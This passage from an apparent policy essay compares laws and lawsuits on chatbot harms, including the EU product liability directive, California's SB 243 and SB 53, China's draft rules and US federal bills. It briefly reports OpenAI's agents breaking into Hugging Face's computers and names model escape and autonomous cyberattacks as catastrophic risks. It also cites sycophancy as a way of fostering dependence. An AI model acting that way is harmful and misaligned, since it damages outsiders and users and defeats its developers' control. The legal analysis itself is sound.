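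A developer worried about such claims would want to know whether heavy use makes people clinically ill. Current release tests cannot show this because they grade a model's replies. The developer would need trials that follow users for months and screen them for conditions such as depression.

The directive can treat two identical financial losses differently. If a chatbot makes someone ill and they lose $5,000 in wages, they can recover the money because the loss follows from a personal injury. If the chatbot gives them wrong tax advice that costs them $5,000, they cannot recover it under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will have to pay for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear the losses of its AI agent. Customers may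 have other claims under national law, and some countries are more generous than the United States. French courts, for instance, do not treat purely financial loss as a separate class in ordinary negligence claims.

### Defences that work less well in Europe

Several defences that help OpenAI in American courts would be weaker under the directive. A company cannot use its terms to limit what it owes an injured person, so the $100 limit that Brooks is challenging would have no effect. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse, particularly by children. A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, which would help a claimant like the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her. But a court can still reduce an award if the injured person was partly at fault.

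Claims should also be easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court will also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, a rule similar to the malfunction rule Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence claims. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

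These rules change the incentive to investigate harm. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. Showing that its own staff never looked is not enough. A developer that avoided studying dependence would therefore gain little if university researchers had already found the problem.

People with gradual injuries also get more time to claim. Claimants have three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They must also claim within ten years of the product reaching the market, or within 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

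The biggest uncertainty is whether a chatbot's words are part of the product. Under the introductory notes, information is not a product, and liability should not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice drew a similar distinction under the old rules, holding that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's medical advice is also information. A claimant could reply that ChatGPT generates each answer by running software, and that the EU expressly included software because running it can cause damage. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, developers would face more legal risk from a missing safety feature than from a harmful sentence,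 as they do under Judge Conway's ruling in Garcia's case.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive binds governments, so people generally cannot rely on one against a company until their country has put it into national law. The deadline for doing so is 9 December 2026. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and five countries, including Spain and Portugal, had made no publicly known progress (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government still had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

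The new rules will not cover products that were already on the market, so a claim over GPT-4o would fall under the old ones. Courts may have to decide whether a new model inside an existing app is a new product. Awards for pain and suffering will depend on national law, so the same psychiatric injury could lead to a much larger award in one country than in another. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their insurance covers medically recognised psychological injury. Many general liability policies would not cover it if they followed the usual American definition of bodily injury.

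The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Act mainly requires companies to take precautions and does not give injured users a general right to compensation.

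India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 is a modern statute that keeps the old ranking of injuries. Its product liability rules cover emotional distress only when it accompanies personal injury, illness or property damage, and they do not cover economic loss at all. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, think a chatbot's false statement about a refund could instead count as a deficient service. But the Act excludes free services, which may leave out many chatbot users.

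### California's duties to suicidal users and children

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect the following January. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Character.AI clearly fits that description and ChatGPT probably does, but a bot used only for customer service does not.

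An operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against certain sexual content.

Under SB 243, anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because an operator broke the law's rules can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Unlike Brooks's claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a claim under SB 243 does not also require a loss of money or property, so distress alone might be enough, although courts will have to decide how serious it must be.

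The minimum award matters most for small injuries. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1m, and leaving it out causes $200 of distress to each of 50,000 people, as in harm C. If each successful claimant recovered $200, the chance of a successful claim would have to reach 10% for the safeguard to pay for itself. With a minimum award of $1,000, 2% would be enough. The right to legal fees should also make lawyers more willing to take such cases.

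SB 243 covers many kinds of injury but only a few kinds of conduct. Brooks was an adult who knew he was talking to software, and his delusion was about mathematics. An operator could obey every rule in the statute and still leave a user in his position for three weeks. The statute gives only slightly more protection to the child in Ramakrishnan's example, whom a chatbot distresses with sexual conversation. The operator must try to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct, but a sexual scene played out in text might involve neither.

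The duties to minors also depend on what the operator knows. A company that estimates its users' ages takes on duties that a competitor can avoid by not estimating them. But press attention and claims like Garcia's over missing age checks give companies a reason to check.

### How a count of referrals can become the target

From July 2027, each operator must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from the reports.

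A high referral count could mean that an app detects distress well, that it has many distressed users, or that it shows a helpline number when there is little reason to. Imagine two apps, each with 10,000 conversations a year in which someone expresses suicidal thoughts. The first recognises 9,000 of them and gives one referral in each, for a total of 9,000. The second misses half of them but shows the number three times in each of the other 5,000, and once in each of 10,000 harmless conversations about sad songs. Its total is 25,000, nearly three times as high.

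The banner count is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people have a reason to improve their score. An operator could show its banner more often to look vigilant, or less often to suggest that few of its users are suicidal, without improving what the chatbot says next. The pressure is limited because the statute sets no target and imposes no penalty for a high or low count. But a company's lawyers will like being able to show that it followed its protocol thousands of times, and reporters will probably rank companies by the count.

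An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful figures. Operators would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Readers could have compared referrals with the first figure, although a company could still have influenced it by adjusting its detection system. The second would have measured the chatbot's own behaviour, which is closer to what the Raines complain about. Operators would also have had to undergo regular independent audits and publish summaries of the results, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators removed the audits and replaced both counts with the number of referrals.

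The final text still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". But the annual report may contain only the number of referrals and descriptions of the operator's protocols, so it cannot include the results of those measurements. A better report might include how many people accepted help, or how often independent clinicians thought a referral was appropriate. Both figures would cost more to collect, and the first could require intrusive follow-up with people in distress.

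### Rules aimed at dependence

China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and step in when someone showed extreme emotions or addictive behaviour. They could not make replacing users' social lives a design goal. They would also have to remind adults as well as minors to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

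Users would not have to prove an injury before a provider had to act, which avoids the causation problem that makes dependence so hard to sue over. But to assess everyone's emotional state, a provider must analyse a great deal of private conversation, and its assessment may be wrong. It could also satisfy the rule on breaks with a pop-up that users learn to dismiss. Time spent is easy to measure but is a poor measure of dependence, since one person may spend three hours writing a novel with a chatbot, while another spends ten minutes a day with it and relies on it for every difficult decision.

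### Federal bills that would cover almost every loss

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would go furthest in removing the ranking of harms. Its definition of harm includes physical injury, "financial or reputational injury", emotional distress, and the "distortion of a person's behavior". The distortion would have to be "highly offensive to a reasonable person", and on one reading so would the distress.

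Brooks would have a much better case under this bill. So would the ChatGPT subscriber with the $5,000 tax penalty, because the bill treats AI systems as products and does not exclude purely financial loss. A developer could not use its terms to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit its liability. People could also bring class actions over small losses.

Claimants who blamed a careless design would still generally need to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. For tax advice, that might be a model that declines to answer when unsure. The bill also provides for strict liability, but only for an "unreasonably dangerous" product, and courts might doubt that a chatbot is dangerous if the only harm it risks is financial. The bill's findings state that it does not involve expressive speech, but Congress cannot settle a First Amendment question through its own findings.

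The bill would also revive the old worry about unlimited claims, because its definition of harm includes other losses "deriving from" any of the listed kinds. If wrong advice ruined a small firm, its suppliers and their employees might all claim their losses derived from the firm's. The bill requires the defect to be a proximate cause of the harm, which lets courts reject remote claims, but judges would have to draw much the same line that Cuéllar thought impossible in the gas leak case.

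Durbin predicts in the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that letting victims sue will force companies to design for safety. If the bill did so, developers would have a reason to measure what users lose by following wrong answers. None of them currently publishes such measurements. Developers might also start to care about the distortions of judgement that Anthropic's researchers counted, although sending a message one later regrets would rarely count as highly offensive to a reasonable person. A cheaper response would be to stop answering tax questions, which would protect the developer but leave users who cannot afford an accountant without an answer.

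Later proposals focus more on people outside the conversation. The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

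The clearest example of such an action is an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The victim's losses could be entirely financial, so the draft might help some of the people whom negligence law protects least. But it would not help Brooks, who was the user. Suzanne Adams was a third party, but ChatGPT talked only to her son, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as an action against her. A developer would therefore have more reason to test what its agents do to outsiders than what its chatbot does to its users.

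### Statutes about catastrophes

California's SB 53, signed two weeks before SB 243, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own.

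New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

The words "single incident" exclude nearly every harm that chatbot users have sued over. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year, the total would exceed California's threshold, but no single incident would. Tax penalties of $5,000 each for 250,000 people would not count either, though they would total $1.25bn. These statutes mainly prioritise sudden disasters over accumulated harm, rather than physical injury over financial loss.

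Anthropic's draft federal bill would use much the same threshold. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1bn in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). There is a good argument for reserving this power for disasters, since blocking a model also takes it away from everyone who benefits from it. But a developer would have no reason under the bill to delay releasing a model just because it reinforced delusions.

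SB 53 may help explain why cybersecurity tests have firmer consequences than tests about suicide. A developer that breaks the safety framework it published under the statute can face a civil penalty of up to $1m. No comparable rule requires OpenAI to set a pass mark for self-harm tests and stick to it.

### What the state attorneys general allege

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 could rely on existing definitions of injury. Their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix also describe legal claims over children's data and, in Iowa's case, over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida's suit in June raised similar concerns.

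Consumer-protection statutes generally let a state seek penalties and court orders for misleading business practices without proving that each customer was hurt. If a court imposed a $5,000 penalty for each of 100,000 residents who saw a misleading claim, the total would be $500m, regardless of how many were injured. That is 50 times the award for a death (harm A) in the invented example.

The states could therefore have built their cases around flattery, dependence or bad financial advice. Bernard and Hendrix found that the examples in the complaints focus instead on physical harm and things that can lead to it, including suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions. The states also mention poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking, and they cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

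The attorneys general had less need than Brooks's lawyers to describe chatbot harm in physical terms, but they still put physical danger first. This weakens the idea that tort law alone makes lawyers describe harm that way. The attorneys general may have expected deaths to persuade judges, juries and voters more easily than other harms would, or thought deaths mattered more. The eight complaints overlap heavily, though, so they reflect far fewer than eight independent choices.

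Such suits would lead a developer to check whether its public statements are true. A company that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers would want evidence from tests with realistic teenage users, and one that calls it "trustworthy and reliable" would want to know how often it answers tax questions incorrectly. But the company could also comply by promising less. It might replace a specific safety score with a vague statement that no test could disprove, or publish fewer results. Leaving out an important danger can also be misleading, so the company could not withhold everything, but it would still have some room to say less.

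### Whether developers' attention followed the laws

| Law or suit | Harm it concerns | What a developer would have most reason to measure |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Physical injury, diagnosed mental illness, damage to property and private data | Whether long use makes people clinically ill |
| SB 243 | Any injury caused by breaking a short list of duties | Referrals to crisis services; how long known minors stay online |
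| China's draft rules | Extreme emotions and dependence | Users' dependence and time spent |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Almost any loss, including money and distress | What users lose by following bad advice |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models' unintended actions against third parties | What agents do to outsiders |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Disasters above a high threshold | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
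| State attorneys general | Misleading claims of safety | Whether published claims are accurate |

No measure enacted so far makes a developer pay for bad financial advice as such, and only the suits by the attorneys general put much pressure on companies over it. Outside China, the enacted measures do almost as little about dependence among adults.

If statutes direct developers' attention, developers should introduce new tests after new laws pass. OpenAI published its figures on suicide, delusion and emotional reliance two weeks after SB 243 became law, but it had released the improved model ten days before the governor signed the bill. Legislators had been debating the bill for months, so it could have encouraged OpenAI's work on suicide. It doesn't explain the work on delusion and emotional reliance well, because the statute doesn't require developers to measure either.

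For catastrophic risks, developers' policies seem to have shaped the law rather than the reverse. Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies on dangerous capabilities in 2023. Two years later, California's SB 53 required large developers to have such policies and follow them. Legislators may find it easier to require a test that companies already run than to invent one for a harm nobody has learned to measure. That would make laws more likely to address harms that developers already take an interest in, whatever their reasons.
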